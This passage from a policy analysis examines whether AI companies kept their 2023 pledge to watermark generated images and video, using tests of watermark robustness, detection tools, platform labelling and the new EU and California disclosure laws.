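|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Content Credentials | No |
| Gemini | Google | Hidden watermark and metadata | No |
| Firefly | Adobe | Content Credentials | Yes |
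| DreamStudio | Stability AI | Hidden watermark | No |
| Bing Image Creator | Microsoft | Content Credentials | No |

This agrees with the points the same five companies earned for marking images. The check was only partly independent, because a generator could pass if its provider claimed in its documentation that it used a mark. The sample also included no tools from Amazon, Apple or Meta.

The marks were often missing when someone other than the signatory ran its model. Rijsbosch and colleagues found none in images from Stability AI's Stable Diffusion XL when they used it through Hugging Face, although the company's DreamStudio added a watermark. This probably does not break the pledge, since Stability AI released the model before it signed.

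In a separate test in March 2026, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, generated images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. It reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* that files from meta.ai did not seem to have Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Meta could still satisfy the pledge with a watermark alone.

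### Whether the marks survive editing and upload

In July 2026, Reuters tested the hidden watermark in images from Muse Image, Meta's new image generator. According to its report, carried by GDN Online, Meta's detection tool recognised all 40 images that Reuters generated. When Reuters cropped the images to between about a third and a half of their original size, the tool missed 22 of them (55%). With a sample this small, the true miss rate for such crops could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

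Meta had promised that the tool would recognise its images even after editing, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview. It added that the watermark was designed to survive common edits but that heavy cropping might remove it, according to an overview of detection tools by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026). Removing half or more of a picture is a heavy crop, but people routinely do it before posting. If "robust" in the pledge means that a mark survives everyday changes, this result counts against Meta.

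Meta's detector failed to identify some cropped images made with Meta's own AI, but this is little evidence of how other companies' watermarks would perform. Siwei Lyu, a University at Buffalo researcher who had not evaluated Meta's tool, said in the university's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (2026) that the effect of an edit depends on how the watermark is designed.

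Uploading is a bigger problem for Content Credentials. In 2025 the Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and posted it on eight platforms. OpenAI had attached provenance data to the video, as it had promised. The AI Incident Database, which holds a copy of the Post's article, records that all eight platforms removed the data and that only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated. One video is not enough to show how often platforms remove the data, but removal by all eight suggests that it was normal.

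### Whether detection tools recognise marked content

Someone who sees no label can still upload a suspicious file to a detection tool. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS ran 243 detection tests across 13 companies, five of them signatories (Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Seven of the 13 did not appear to have a dedicated public tool, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every image from the company's own generator. Meta and OpenAI both had public tools by then, so at least one signatory's tool missed some of its own company's images.

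The tools also accept different types of media. EBU found that OpenAI's public tool checked images and audio but not video, so people could not use it to check a suspicious Sora clip. The pledge covers video but does not require a public tool.

A viewer also has to know which tool to try. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies running the same open model, each watermarking its output with its own key. Anyone who found one of their images would need to check it with a hundred detectors. Google and OpenAI have reduced this problem a little by sharing SynthID, but a shared watermark only helps if a tool checks for every company that uses it.

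Nvidia, another signatory, instead has a classifier for video from any source. It is intended for newsrooms and content moderators. The EBU had mixed results with the public demo.

Many people will ask a chatbot whether a video is fake. NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, tested chatbots on fake videos made with Sora. When the videos lacked Sora's visible watermark, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of them, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. With the watermark intact, ChatGPT missed 7.5%, Grok (from xAI, which did not sign the pledge) missed 30%, and Google's Gemini missed none. NewsGuard found that ChatGPT said it could not detect AI-generated content in only 2.5% of tests, and a confident wrong answer is worse than no answer. These errors do not break the pledge, because ChatGPT was not the detection tool that OpenAI had promised, but a user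 could reasonably expect OpenAI's chatbot to recognise OpenAI's videos.

### Whether platforms label marked content

Most people never check a file themselves, so they depend on the platform to label it. Indicator has audited five platforms twice. In the first audit in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

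For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos. Every file came from a signatory's tool, and signatories also own three of the five platforms:

| Platform | Owned by a signatory? | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes (Microsoft) | 67% |
| Pinterest | No | 67% |
| YouTube | Yes (Google) | About 50% |
| TikTok | No | About a third |
| Instagram | Yes (Meta) | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

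All the platforms except Instagram had improved since October. The percentages apply only to the mix of files Indicator uploaded. Results also depended on how Indicator had made each file and which device it used for the upload.

Whether a platform labelled a file depended heavily on whose tool had made it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026). The files that YouTube missed must therefore all have come from the tools of Meta or of Google, which owns YouTube.

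Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. He expected more of them to start displaying it.

### Whether viewers notice and understand a label

The evidence is weakest on whether viewers can recognise and understand marked content, where it consists of informed judgements rather than experimental results. Indicator's audits counted labels but did not test how people interpreted them. Rijsbosch and colleagues doubt that an average user fully understands the visible marks now in use, and Indicator lists people's difficulty in interpreting labels among the remaining problems.

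Viewers cannot see most marks. Only nine of the 50 generators in Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample put a visible mark on the image, and five of those nine let users remove it or left it off in the paid version. Among the five signatories' tools, only Firefly added one. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", meaning that a company can mark an image exactly as the law requires while a friend who receives it in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

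Patchy labelling also makes a missing label hard to interpret. Suppose that half the images in someone's feed are AI-generated and that the platform never labels a real one. If the platform labels 67% of the generated images, as Pinterest did in the March audit, an unlabelled image still has a 25% chance of being AI-generated. At Instagram's rate of 14%, the chance is 46%, only slightly below the 50% chance for any image in the feed.

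Viewers who assume that unlabelled content is real can easily be misled. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media* (2025) describes a TikTok video of the White House with what sounded like Trump berating his Cabinet over the release of documents about Jeffrey Epstein. The video had no AI label, and according to NewsGuard it drew more than 3 million views within days.

### The companies' reply

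The companies respond that Content Credentials and hidden watermarks are meant to back each other up, so neither has to survive in every case, and that platforms have to read both. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's 2025 findings and said labelling was a work in progress.

Three platforms labelled all the OpenAI content tested in March 2026, which shows that labelling can work when a company marks its files consistently and the platform checks them. But OpenAI did not adopt SynthID until May, so those labels don't show that the two marks work better together. Combining them is sensible, but it helps only if the platform or the viewer has a tool that reads the watermark, and the Reuters test shows that a watermark can fail too.

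Blaming the platforms is least convincing when a signatory owns one. Meta controls both its image generator and Instagram, and Google controls both Gemini and YouTube, so neither needs another company's cooperation to label its own output. OpenAI and Adobe have a better excuse because they own none of the five platforms.

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the March results confirm that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is too harsh a criticism of the 2023 pledge, which does not require platforms to label anything. It is fairer when applied to Meta, LinkedIn and Google, whose executives publicly promised in 2024 to help users identify AI-generated content.

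### Whether the pledge is still in effect

In the White House document of July 2023, the companies said they intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Laws in the European Union and California now cover much of what the pledge covers.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable format. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, unless the use is personal and non-professional. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the EU market had until 2 December to start marking their output. That grace period has now ended, and a provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to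 €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It required AI providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a public detection tool, which the pledge does not require. On 30 September the state enacted SB 1000, an amendment that took effect immediately, removed the million-user threshold and rewrote the rules on detection and provenance data, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. A 2025 amendment had already extended the act to large online platforms, which decide whether viewers see a label.

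Legal duties have not yet produced reliable tools. In Indicator's August test, seven companies had no dedicated public detector and seemed to be breaking the new rules. On the day the EU's grace period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations* that companies were also struggling to let people check AI-generated text. The EU law covers such text, but the pledge does not.

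The White House Accord, which six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, does not appear to replace the pledge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, none of which concerns marking content. The Accord is also voluntary, not a regulation, so it could not end the 2023 commitments under their own terms.

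It is less clear whether the EU and California laws could end the pledge on marking. The 2023 document does not specify whose regulations count, or whether one commitment can lapse while the other seven continue. A signatory could argue that the pledge ended in August 2026, when both laws began to apply. But it is probably better read as continuing, because the companies made their promises to the US government and the document presents them as a step towards American legislation. Whether the pledge still applies matters mainly to people outside the EU and California, whom neither law was written to protect.
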